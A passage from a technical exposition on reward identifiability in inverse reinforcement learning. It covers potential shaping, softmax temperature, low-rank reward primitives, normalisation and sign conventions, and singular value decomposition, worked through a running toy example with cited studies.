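A perfectly optimal agent goes home and stays there in both demonstrations, because home has the highest reward both times. It would behave the same way if we doubled either total reward or replaced (4, 2, 2, 0) with (4, 3, −50, 1). The learner can't tell the two demonstrations apart, let alone discover that the agent has a second primitive.

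Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions share their optimal actions. A reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action may lead. Ψ acts as a new value function, and we may choose it freely. The optimal actions then have to earn just enough to reach equality, while the others can be as bad as we like. Positive scaling is only a small part of this freedom.

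A noisy agent's behaviour reveals much more about its total reward. Suppose the agent follows the maximum-entropy (or softmax) policy, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ sets how noisy the choices are. In this world the agent has the same options wherever it goes, so the values of its moves differ only in the destination's reward, discounted once. At temperature 1 it therefore moves to a place with reward r with probability proportional to exp(r/2). In the first demonstration it chooses home 53.4% of the time, the well and the stream 19.7% each, and the meadow 7.2%. In the second it chooses home 92.7% of the time, the well and the stream 2.8% each, and the meadow 1.7%.

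The learner can infer differences in total reward from these frequencies. Home is e² times as likely as the meadow in the first demonstration, so its reward must be higher by 4. Doubling the total reward would raise home's share from 53.4% to 77.6%, so the learner can now infer the scale too.

But this works only if the learner knows the temperature. An agent with total reward (8, 4, 4, 0) and temperature 2 behaves exactly like the original, because behaviour depends only on r/λ. The same problem arises with Mangin and Oudeyer's downhill-rolling agent if the learner doesn't know the constant that converts steepness into speed, since a faster demonstrator then looks like one with larger costs.

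### Potential shaping

Even at a known temperature, an agent can trade reward now against reward later without changing its choices. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel except the potential of the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the agent has no reason to choose differently.

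In the example, let Φ be the total reward. The reward for being in a place then cancels, leaving half the reward of the destination. The first demonstrator gets 4 for being at home under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it gets 2 for choosing to go or stay there and nothing for being there. The values of a few plans show why this makes no difference to its behaviour.

| Plan | Original value | Shaped value |
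|---|---|---|
| Start at home and stay | 8 | 4 |
| Start at home, move to the well and stay | 6 | 2 |
| Start in the meadow, move home and stay | 4 | 4 |
| Start in the meadow, move to the well and stay | 2 | 2 |

Shaping subtracts 4 from the return of every plan that starts at home and doesn't change the return of plans that start in the meadow. Going to the well instead of home lowers the agent's return by 2 in every case.

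For noisy agents of this kind there is little else to worry about. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which leads to the softmax policy above. They show that for any function v of the state there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

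r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over next states. Behaviour therefore says nothing about v. If we build two rewards from different functions v and v′, they differ by a shaping term with potential v′ − v. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π, which describes an agent that never needs to look ahead.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n remain free. Our world has 4 places and 4 moves, so a reward that may depend on both has 16 numbers, and behaviour determines 12 independent combinations of them.

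Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that a reward that depends on where an action leads can vary in one further way without changing behaviour. If a path leads to the well or the stream with equal probability, only the average of the two rewards affects the choice to take it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, finding that rewards are identifiable up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

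Most of the freedom disappears if the learner may assume that rewards depend only on the state. The shaped reward in the table depends on the destination, so this assumption rules it out. In our world, only a constant added to every place's reward remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that more can remain undetermined in other worlds. Suppose an agent always alternates between daytime places and night-time places. We can add c to the reward of every daytime place and subtract c/γ from the reward of every night-time place, and after discounting, each daytime change cancels with the night-time change that follows it.

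### Places the agent never goes

These results assume that the learner knows the policy in every state. A softmax agent eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data the learner lacks the policy only in states the agent cannot reach. An optimal agent that starts at home never leaves, so the learner sees none of its choices elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards in these unvisited states can vary greatly but not arbitrarily, since a large enough reward at the stream would have made the agent leave home.

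A softmax agent has the same problem to a lesser degree when data is limited. We expect fewer than two visits to the meadow in 100 steps of the second demonstration. Tran and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which a higher temperature spreads the visits more widely but makes the agent's preferences harder to infer from its choices.

### When the scale differs between demonstrations

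Suppose the learner recovers each total reward up to its own positive factor, perhaps because the demonstrators have different unknown temperatures. If C is the diagonal matrix of these factors c₁, …, c_N, the learner sees

DAC

instead of DA. The columns still span the same space, so the number of primitives does not seem to change. But each demonstration's weights now carry their own factor, so we can no longer compare the home primitive's weight in one demonstration with its weight in the other.

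Rescaling the primitives multiplies the rows of A, and unknown temperatures multiply its columns. Write a_ki for the weight of primitive k in demonstration i. After both changes it becomes a_ki·c_i/s_k, where s_k is the factor applied to primitive k. The combination

(a₁₁a₂₂)/(a₂₁a₁₂)

stays the same, because every c and every s appears once above the line and once below it. In the example it is (1 × 1)/(2 × 2) = ¼. If we divide the home primitive by 4 and then triple the second total reward, the weights become (4, 2) and (24, 3), and the combination is (4 × 3)/(2 × 24) = ¼ again.

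The weight of home relative to water is a quarter as large in the first demonstration as in the second. This ratio of ratios requires no common unit for the primitives or the demonstrators, and sign flips do not change it, but the weights in it must be non-zero. With K primitives and N demonstrations, there are (K − 1)(N − 1) independent ratios of this kind.

These ratios of ratios are not invariant under a general change of basis. If g₁ + g₂ replaces g₂, for example, the weights become (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and the ratio of ratios becomes −½. A ratio of ratios is therefore meaningful only if something else rules out mixing the primitives.

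### When the shaping differs between demonstrations

Shaping is a bigger problem, because it can add dimensions that the true rewards don't have. If the learner estimates each total reward separately, estimate i is D·aᵢ plus its own shaping term. A potential has one number per state, so in our world these terms can span four dimensions. With enough demonstrations, the matrix of estimated total rewards can have rank 6, although the agent has only two primitives. In a grid world with 25 cells and two primitives, it could have rank 27.

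This can easily happen in practice. A learner that takes λ log π as its reward, which amounts to choosing v = 0, has in effect shaped each total reward by that demonstrator's own value function. These value functions are not generally weighted sums of K basic ones, even when the rewards are. Estimating the total rewards first and factorising them afterwards does not avoid the problem, but fitting D and A jointly does, because every total reward then has to come from the same K columns.

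A linear map can remove the shaping before the factorisation. For any fixed reference policy μ, the map takes a reward function and computes the value of taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards, then subtracts the average of this value over the actions μ would choose in s. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the action is than what μ would do. Shaping changes the value of every action in s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the subtraction removes it.

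Both steps are linear in the reward, so we can write them as a single matrix L. If U is the matrix of shaping terms, then LU = 0 and

L(DA + U) = (LD)A

L does not change the weights. In the example, let μ always select the walk to the meadow. Then L turns the first total reward into (2, 1, 1, 0) and the second into (4, ½, ½, 0), and it gives the same results for their shaped versions. Each entry now refers to the place the agent moves to. The primitives become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½, 0), and their weights are still (1, 2) and (2, 1).

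The learner recovers LD this way, not D. Each primitive could also have its own shaping term, which can't be identified from behaviour as long as all demonstrations share it. These terms add K free parameters per state to the K² from the change of basis. Some methods of comparing reward functions ignore shaping, so they treat all these versions of a primitive as the same.

The map also has to leave the primitives distinguishable, which means that LD must have full column rank. The example needed a meadow to meet this condition. A constant reward is a special case of shaping, and without the meadow the constant (1, 1, 1) equals ¼g₁ + g₂. Subtracting 2 from every entry of (4, 2, 2) gives (2, 0, 0), so an agent with weights (1, 2) behaves exactly like one with weights (½, 0), which gives water no weight. In a world with only home and water, liking water leads to the same behaviour as disliking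 home. Even a learner that knew both primitives couldn't determine the weights.

Shehab and colleagues instead search for the shaping. Their agent's reward changes over time, so behaviour leaves a separate value function undetermined at each time step. Among all the sequences of rewards that explain the policy, they look for one that needs the fewest features by minimising the rank of the matrix of rewards. The condition that the rewards explain the policy is linear, so they can replace the rank with a convex substitute and solve the problem efficiently. Minimising the rank removes the spurious dimensions, but many dictionaries achieve the same minimum, including those in which each primitive has its own shaping term.

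They also study rewards that stay constant for long periods and switch as rarely as possible. An algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts another. They prove that this minimises the number of switches.

### Pooling demonstrations with different gaps

Unvisited places leave missing entries in the matrix of total rewards, and a shared dictionary of primitives can fill in some of them. Suppose a third demonstration shows rewards of 4 at home, 1 at the well and 0 in the meadow, but never visits the stream. The first two demonstrations imply that the stream is always worth as much as the well, so its reward must be 1. If only one of those two had visited the stream, the learner would know the stream's reward under one mixture of the primitives but couldn't work it out for a different mixture.

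Tran and colleagues build on this idea with a low-rank model of choices. For each demonstrator, which they call a task, they define an action's logit as the logarithm of its probability relative to that of a reference action. They model the matrix of logits for N tasks as a product WΦ, where Φ contains only k basis functions, and fit both factors to all the observed choices at once.

They point out that this is an approximation. Rewards built from k primitives don't generally give logits of rank k, because planning is nonlinear. The logits in our example have rank 2, but only because every place is one step from every other. One reason to accept the approximation is that we can test how well it holds, because choices, unlike rewards, are observable.

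To turn choices into rewards, the method has to settle the shaping. It assumes that every task's true reward satisfies

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

for a reference policy μ and a function g that the analyst chooses in advance. Exactly one reward then fits each policy, and it is

r = L(u − g) + g

where u is the log-policy and L is the advantage map described above. The reward is affine in the log-policy, meaning linear apart from a fixed offset. This makes the method fast. It applies L to the k basis functions and combines the results, instead of solving a separate problem for each of the N tasks. The shortcut leaves out a correction for turning logits into log-probabilities, and the theory covers only the exact version. In a direct comparison the exact version did better in five of twelve cases, the shortcut in five, and two were too close to call.

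The theory requires a number c₀ to be positive, which is possible even if some tasks never visit some states. Roughly, c₀ is the smallest fraction of the squared error in the logits that can fall on the observed parts of the data, weighted by how often each task visits each state. The minimum is taken over the errors the estimator is likely to make. If c₀ were zero, the estimates could be wrong without the error showing in the observed data. In an example with two tasks and two states, c₀ is at least 1/76 even though one task never visits one of the states. For c₀ to be positive, the tasks that visit each state must, at a minimum, together cover all the latent directions. This is the earlier requirement of linearly independent weights, applied state by state.

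Under these conditions, Tran and colleagues prove that the error in the logits shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, and they bound how poorly a planner can perform in a new environment using the learned rewards. The guarantees cover the whole logit matrix and each task's total reward, but not the individual basis functions, because a change of basis leaves every quantity in the theorem unchanged.

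The experiments use three simulated domains: a grid of four rooms with coloured objects, a motorway, and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks. In each, the true rewards are weighted sums of four features hidden from the learners. For each task, the table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states visited in other tasks but not in that one, with 128 tasks and 500 decisions per task. GenPQR and IQ-Learn fit each task separately, while the clustering method sorts tasks into four groups.

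| Method | Motorway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank logits | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GenPQR, per task | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| IQ-Learn, per task | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Clustering | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Pooling matters most when data are scarce. With eight motorway tasks and 100 decisions each, the low-rank method scores 0.88 and GenPQR scores −0.11, so the rewards GenPQR fits separately point slightly in the wrong direction. The low-rank method also scales better. At 128 tasks, it is about 13 times as fast as GenPQR on the motorway, 6 times as fast in the four rooms and 4 times as fast in the recommender.

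In another test, the experimenters made the recommender show users less and less of their favourite topic, which pushed them into states they had rarely visited. For every additional 10 percentage points of time in unfamiliar states, the return of policies planned with the rewards from GenPQR and IQ-Learn fell by about 17 points. The return for the low-rank method did not change significantly.

An experiment tested whether coverage was the cause by deleting data from the tasks that contributed most to one latent direction at selected states. The error grew mainly in that direction, and it grew more than when the same number of observations were deleted without targeting that direction.

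These are good results for total rewards, but correlations between total rewards can't show whether any basis function matches one of the four features. The number of basis functions isn't a reliable guide to the primitives either. Accuracy stopped improving at k = 4 in the recommender, but it kept rising beyond four in the other two domains, as expected if planning adds dimensions to the logits.

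### What other environments and discount factors add

Fixing the shaping by convention is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can give wrong predictions when something changes. Suppose the first demonstrator becomes more patient, with its discount factor rising from ½ to 0.9. If its true reward is 4 for being at home, it will now choose home 73.6% of the time. If its true reward is 2 for moving there, as in the shaped version, it will still choose home 53.4% of the time, because its next move doesn't affect anything later. The normalisation that Tran and colleagues use is therefore a substantive assumption about the agent when the learned reward has to work under different conditions.

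In the same example, someone who had watched the agent at both discount factors could tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this fails when one can shape the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same function both times.

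Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. Each expert has an unknown value function, so with n states there are 2n unknowns. Because both experts share the reward, Cao and colleagues' formula has to give the same result for each, which supplies one linear equation for every state and action:

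(I − γ₁T₁ₐ)v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂ₐ)v₂ = λ(log π₂ − log π₁)

where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the transition matrices for action a. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix on the left has rank 2n − 1, the highest possible, since behaviour never reveals the constant. In their random environments with 18 states the rank was 35 in all 100 trials, as required. In a grid world with 100 states, changing either the amount of random movement or the discount factor was enough.

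Some rewards can't be recovered from behaviour, however many experts one observes. Suppose the agent can't influence part of the state, such as the weather. A primitive that rewards sunshine then has no effect on how the agent acts in any environment, whatever the primitive's weight.

The learner may still be able to predict behaviour. In a grid world with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to find an optimal policy for a new pattern, although the reward remained unidentifiable. This can fail when rewards may depend on where an action leads. If an action led to the well or the stream at random during learning and always leads to the stream afterwards, the learner knows only the action's old average reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then be arbitrarily wrong wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

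Knowing the primitives helps more than adding experts. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. Two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, well short of the 799 needed. But once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three given features (output, existing capital and new investment), the same two experts were enough to determine it exactly, including the constant. The constant was recoverable because no weighted sum of the features is constant, which is also why the meadow helped earlier. This is the dictionary model with D known in advance, so the learner had to find only the weights.

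## What does normalising the primitives or the weights settle?

Learned primitives don't come with their own units, unlike known features such as capital or investment, so researchers impose units by convention. This normalisation picks one of a family of dictionaries that explain the demonstrations equally well. It makes results easier to compare, but also affects what the weights seem to show about the demonstrator.

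### The size of each primitive

Each of the usual size conventions divides a primitive by some measure of its size and multiplies its weights by the same number. Multiplying a primitive by a positive constant multiplies its measured size by that constant, so the division cancels the rescaling. The table applies four such conventions to the running example, with primitives (4, 0, 0, 0) for home and (0, 1, 1, 0) for water.

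| Convention | Size of home | Size of water | Weights, first demonstration | Weights, second demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | – | – | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Largest absolute value is 1 | 4 | 1 | (4, 2) | (8, 1) |
| Euclidean length is 1 | 4 | 1.41 | (4, 2.83) | (8, 1.41) |
| Sum of absolute values is 1 | 4 | 2 | (4, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Variance over the places is 1 | 1.73 | 0.5 | (1.73, 1) | (3.46, 0.5) |

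In the first demonstration, water has a larger weight than home in the original units, a smaller one when each primitive is scaled to unit length, and an equal one when each primitive is scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1. As before, only comparisons between demonstrations are reliable. The home weight, for example, doubles from the first demonstration to the second in every row.

Each convention removes the K rescaling parameters but leaves the signs, the order and all the mixing undetermined. We can normalise a mixed dictionary as easily as the true one. Scaled to unit length, the equivalent primitives (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1, 0) become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.94, 0.24, 0.24, 0), and with weights (−4, 8.49) and (4, 4.24) they still fit perfectly.

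Unit Euclidean length is the usual normalisation in dictionary learning. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (2013) describes it as a common way to avoid trivial solutions, and gives a unit sum of absolute values as an alternative for non-negative dictionaries. Euclidean length is a weak basis for scaling rewards because it depends on how finely the map divides the world. If we split the stream into 15 cells, the number of 1s in the water primitive rises from two to 16, its length rises to 4, and the first demonstration's weights become (4, 8).

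The largest value doesn't depend on the map's resolution, but it is a single entry, so one badly estimated reward changes every weight on that primitive. Variance depends on which places we include. Without the meadow, the home weight in the first demonstration would be twice the water weight instead of 1.73 times. We could also count each place by how often the agent visits it, but then all demonstrations have to share the same counts. If each used its own, the home weight would be 2.00 in the first demonstration and 2.08 in the second, and we would miss that it had doubled.

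The choice of normalisation matters most when the next step compares weights with one another. *Simultaneous Codeword Optimization (SimCO) for Dictionary Update and Learning* (2011) notes that sparse coding algorithms, which try to explain data with few non-zero weights, rely heavily on the weights' magnitudes. A learner that kept only the largest weight in the first demonstration would keep water if the primitives were in their original units, but home if they were scaled to unit length.

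Eldagla and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they built artificial users to test reward models. Each user had positive or negative weights on concepts such as confidence, and the concepts' scales differed by a factor of five. They standardised the concept scores so that all concepts contributed comparably. They also had to check that the rewards generating the users' choices were distinct, because users who looked different on the unscaled concepts could have almost parallel rewards, with a cosine of about 0.95.

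### Ranges, natural units and offsets

Multi-attribute decision analysis, which helps people choose between options that differ in several respects, has long dealt with the same issue. Someone looking for a flat might say that rent matters more than the commute, but we learn little from this until we know the range of each. If the available rents differ by £10 a month and the commutes by an hour, the person should probably choose by commute. Analysts using swing weighting, a standard technique, therefore ask people how much they would value moving an attribute from its worst available level to its best.

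We can do the same here by dividing each primitive by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. The first demonstration's weights are then (4, 2), so moving from the worst place to the best on the home primitive is worth twice as much as the same move on the water primitive. This claim about the agent is meaningful only for this set of places, and only if home and water really are its primitives.

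Known features can have real-world units, such as minutes and pounds. Suppose a commuter's reward falls by 0.1 for each minute of travel and by 0.5 for each pound of cost. The commuter would then pay £0.20 to save a minute, or £12 to save an hour, whichever unit the model uses for time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, cautions that such coefficients support a value of time only if the scale is normalised and time and cost are exogenous (unrelated to the unobserved influences on the choice). A learned primitive has no such units, so the ratio of two learned weights cannot be interpreted in this way.

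Adding a constant offset to a primitive doesn't change behaviour in the running example, but it can change the primitive's measured size. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes two common ways to fix offsets in each state: set the reward of a reference action to zero, or make the rewards of all actions sum to zero. For rewards that depend only on the place, we can set the reward of a reference place to zero instead. The table above uses the meadow. If we use home, the home primitive becomes (0, −4, −4, −4), its absolute values sum to 12 instead of 4, and the second-to-last row of the table gives (12, 4) for the first demonstration. Adding a constant doesn't change the range or variance, but with the other measures we have to fix the offset before normalising.

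### Weights that sum to one

One can also normalise the weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a method for adapting language models to individual users, gives each user non-negative weights that sum to one.

Suppose we require only that each column of A sums to one, or **1**ᵀA = **1**ᵀ, where **1** is a column of K ones. After a change of basis M, the weights become M⁻¹A, which also satisfy the condition if **1**ᵀM⁻¹A = **1**ᵀA. When A has full row rank, we can cancel it to get **1**ᵀM = **1**ᵀ, so every column of M must sum to one. The only diagonal matrix with this property is the identity, so the condition removes all rescalings, including sign flips. It leaves reordering and K² − K parameters of mixing. Requiring non-negative weights as well restricts the mixing further, and under additional conditions eliminates it.

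Unlike unit length, the condition that weights sum to one can rule out the true primitives. In the example, both demonstrations have raw weights that sum to 3, so we can triple the primitives and get the weights (⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅓). An agent with raw weights (1, 1) would then have (⅓, ⅓), which sum to only ⅔. No other pair of primitives satisfies the condition for all three agents, because two primitives with weights that sum to one can only produce total rewards on a straight line, and the agents' total rewards, (4, 2, 2), (8, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1), don't lie on one.

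Researchers may instead fit the weights freely, then divide each demonstration's weights by their sum to report them as percentages. This doesn't settle the primitives' units. The first demonstration comes out as 33% home and 67% water in the original units, 67% home and 33% water when each primitive is scaled so that its largest value is 1, and 50% each when each primitive is scaled so that its values sum to 1. Dividing by the sum also discards how strongly each demonstrator cares overall. Agents with weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) get the same percentages, although the second makes fewer mistakes at the same temperature.

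Angles between weight vectors have the same defect. The cosine of the angle between the two demonstrations' weights is 0.80 in the original units, 0.94 when each primitive is scaled so that its largest value is 1, and zero when the two total rewards are themselves the primitives. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses this problem in recommender systems, which describe users and items by learned lists of numbers. In one case, a permissible rescaling makes every item similar only to itself. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings of the same fitted model gave very different patterns of similarity. One remedy the paper proposes is to compare the products instead, which here means comparing total rewards. The cosine between the total rewards (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) is 0.90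 in every basis.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but argues for keeping the vectors at unit length during training, because normalising them afterwards can't undo a rescaling. Fixing the lengths of our weights in this way would usually rule out rescaling, but not rotation. Bouhsine's proof that it always rules out rescaling has a gap. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) keep their lengths if we multiply each first entry by √1.5 and each second entry by √0.5.

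### Choosing a sign

A simple way to fix a primitive's sign is to make the entry with the largest absolute value positive. This only chooses one of the 2ᴷ sign patterns. The rule fails when there is a tie. For example, the primitive (0, 1, −1, 0), which rewards the well and penalises the stream, satisfies the rule both before and after its sign is flipped. If the nonzero entries are instead 1.01 and −1, a small estimation error can decide the sign.

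Flipping the sign of a primitive is harmless as long as its weights flip too, but it becomes dangerous when someone trains an agent to maximise that primitive alone.

This can happen when several people judge an agent's behaviour and some of them are unreliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, model experts who compare pairs of trajectories, which are recorded stretches of behaviour. Expert k prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

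σ(α_k(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), R is a reward shared by all the experts and α_k is the learner's trust in expert k. A positive trust means that the expert's answers tend to follow R, zero means that they are random, and a negative trust means that they are systematically reversed. In effect this is a dictionary with one primitive, R, and one weight for each expert. With a single primitive there is nothing to mix, so only size, sign and offset can be ambiguous.

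Their theorem confirms this. The comparisons determine the products α_k(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), so any rival reward R′ must multiply all the differences that one expert has judged by a common factor. If two experts have judged the same pair, and its trajectories differ in reward, they must share that factor. Provided that chains of such overlaps link all the experts, and chains of comparisons link all the trajectories, one factor a applies everywhere and

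R′ = aR + b and α′_k = α_k/a

for some constant b. The method then divides every trust value by the largest absolute one. This forces a to be 1 or −1, so only the constant and the sign remain. The constant is harmless, but with the wrong sign the agent learns to do the opposite of what the reliable experts want.

Comparison data cannot determine the sign, however much is collected, so Hosseini and colleagues use a majority rule to choose it. Training starts with zero reward and equal positive trust in every expert, which makes the first update roughly a vote. With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, this found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs, compared with 36% of runs that started from a large random reward. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, the rule chose the wrong sign in all or nearly all runs. Across every mixture of ten experts, each reliable, random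 or reversed, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and close to half the time when the two were equal in number.

The rule also worked in robot simulations where the experts judged separate sets of trajectories, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With one reversed expert out of four, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. The success rate stayed near zero with a standard method that treats all experts as equally reliable.

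The majority rule assumes that reversed answers are mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues warn that it could override a minority with legitimately different values. In a dictionary of many demonstrators' rewards, opposite signs may be what we want to learn. If half the travellers seek out crowds and half avoid them, the majority rule can't give the crowd primitive a stable sign, and there is no reason to call either half unreliable.

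### Choosing an order

Scaling the primitives to unit length makes their lengths equal, so to order them by size we need a measure that rescaling doesn't change. One is the length of the primitive times the length of its row of weights. In the example, this is 8.94 for home and 3.16 for water. Sorting by this measure selects one of the K! orders unless some sizes are equal. If m primitives tie, their m! orders remain, and when sizes are nearly equal, the order can change from one run to the next.

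Ordering primitives by how much each explains is harder, because they can overlap. The squared entries of the two total rewards sum to 90. The home primitive contributes 80 and water 10, so their shares are 89% and 11%. For the equivalent primitives (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1), the contributions are 32 and 90, or 36% and 100%. These add up to more than the total because the two primitives partly cancel in the total rewards. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a model of people's preferences whose directions have unit length but needn't be perpendicular. It orders the directions by the variance along each one, but calculates what several directions explain together from the space they span, so that overlaps aren't counted twice.

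### Squared penalties

Many methods add to the loss a penalty that grows with the size of the primitives or weights, instead of imposing a convention. The notation ‖X‖² means the sum of the squared entries of a matrix X.

A penalty on the product, λ‖DA‖², removes none of the ambiguity, because it depends only on the total rewards, which a change of basis doesn't alter. It can still stop the total rewards from growing too large, and Eldagla and colleagues use penalties of this kind. Because their basis remains arbitrary, they report only each user's total reward direction and the direction all users share.

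A penalty on the weights alone doesn't settle the scale either. Multiplying the primitives by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves the fit unchanged but divides the penalty, λ‖A‖², by 100. We can repeat this forever, so the loss has no minimum. Shenfeld and colleagues added such a penalty to a model of language-model users after finding that either the weights or the base rewards tended to grow large. They report that training then converged more consistently. The final scale must still have depended on something besides the penalty, such as the starting point or when training stopped.

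Dictionary-learning papers avoid the problem by bounding the dictionary. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) points out that arbitrarily long dictionary vectors would make its objective arbitrarily small. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) limits each vector's length to 1, and the best solution reaches that limit.

Penalising both factors equally, with λ(‖D‖² + ‖A‖²), has a much stronger effect. Consider a small change of basis M = I + εX. To first order in ε, it changes ‖D‖² + ‖A‖² by

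2ε · trace(X(DᵀD − AAᵀ))

At any minimum, this must be zero for every X, so DᵀD = AAᵀ. The penalty therefore removes the imbalance that plain gradient descent preserves.

If DM and M⁻¹A also satisfy this condition, the two conditions together give PGP = G, where G = DᵀD and P = MMᵀ. Since P and G are positive definite, P must be the identity, so M is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. All such M leave the penalty unchanged because they preserve the lengths of vectors. For six primitives, this leaves 15 of the 36 parameters free. If we penalise only the weights but require each primitive to have unit length, only the rotations that give all primitives equal length remain. This adds five conditions and generally leaves 10 parameters free.

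Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved the corresponding result for linear autoencoders, networks that compress data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. With one number in each layer, a data variance of 4 and λ = 1, every pair of numbers whose product is 0.8 is equally good if the penalty is on the product. Penalising the numbers separately leaves two solutions, (0.87, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.87). These differ by a flip of sign, which is the only form the rotations can take when there is one primitive.

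The surviving solutions may not include the demonstrator's primitives. The condition DᵀD = AAᵀ requires the dot product of any two primitives to equal the dot product of their rows of weights. In the example, the primitives are perpendicular, so their dot product is 0, but their rows of weights, (1, 2) and (2, 1), have a dot product of 4. No rescaling can make these equal. The best rescaling of the true primitives has a penalty of 24.2λ, while some mixtures of them have a penalty of 22.3λ. A learner that minimises this penalty will not return the true primitives, even though they fit perfectly.

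### Singular value decomposition

The lower figure comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of pieces σ_k·u_k·v_kᵀ. The u_k are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and in decreasing order. If they all differ, each piece is unique, and u_k and v_k can change only by flipping sign together. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a short proof that half of ‖D‖² + ‖A‖² is at least the sum of the singular values of DA. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so the half-sum is at least ‖D‖·‖A‖, and a standard inequality shows that this product is at least the sum of the singular values. Multiplying both u_k and v_k by √σ_k reaches the bound.

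For the matrix whose columns are (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1), the singular values are 9.31 and 1.82, and the axes are

(0.96, 0.20, 0.20) and (−0.28, 0.68, 0.68)

with weights of (4.64, 1.58) in the first demonstration and (8.07, −0.91) in the second. The first axis rewards home and, to a lesser extent, water. The second rewards water and penalises home. Someone who took these axes for the agent's goals would conclude that in the second demonstration it was avoiding water, although its true weight on water is 1.

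The decomposition can recover the true primitives, up to size and sign, if they are perpendicular, their rows of weights are also perpendicular, and the resulting singular values differ. When weights can't be negative, two rows are perpendicular only if the two primitives never occur in the same demonstration. So if any demonstration mixes primitives, the axes it finds can't all be the true ones.

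Principal component analysis first subtracts the average demonstration, so it requires uncorrelated weights instead, which non-negative mixtures can have. But our two demonstrations differ only by (4, −1, −1), which trades home against water, so centring leaves only that axis.

Equal singular values leave the axes undetermined, even when the primitives are perpendicular and each demonstration pursues only one of them. Suppose the agent pursues only home in one demonstration and only water in the other, with total rewards (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2.83, 2.83). Both have length 4, so the singular values are equal, and rotating the two axes by any angle gives an equally valid decomposition. If the singular values are only nearly equal, small errors in the total rewards can rotate the axes by a large angle.

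Training with unequal penalties selects the same axes. Suppose we penalise the second primitive and its weights more heavily than the first. This amounts to an equal penalty on both plus an extra penalty on the second. The equal penalty is the same for every rotation of the best solution. The extra penalty is smallest when the second primitive's contribution is as small as possible, and no dictionary that fits exactly can make that contribution smaller than the second singular value. The extra penalty therefore selects the singular axes and their order. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that only signs remain free in linear autoencoders with such penalties, provided no two penalties are equal and no two axes have equal variance.

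The "eventually" in their title refers to slow training. Gradient descent finds the right space quickly but then rotates very slowly towards the right axes. Their analysis shows that the steepest curvature of the loss is at least 83 times the flattest when six axes have variances 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and at least 583 times when ten axes have variances from 10 down to 1. The loss barely changes during the slow phase, so a learner can easily stop too early.

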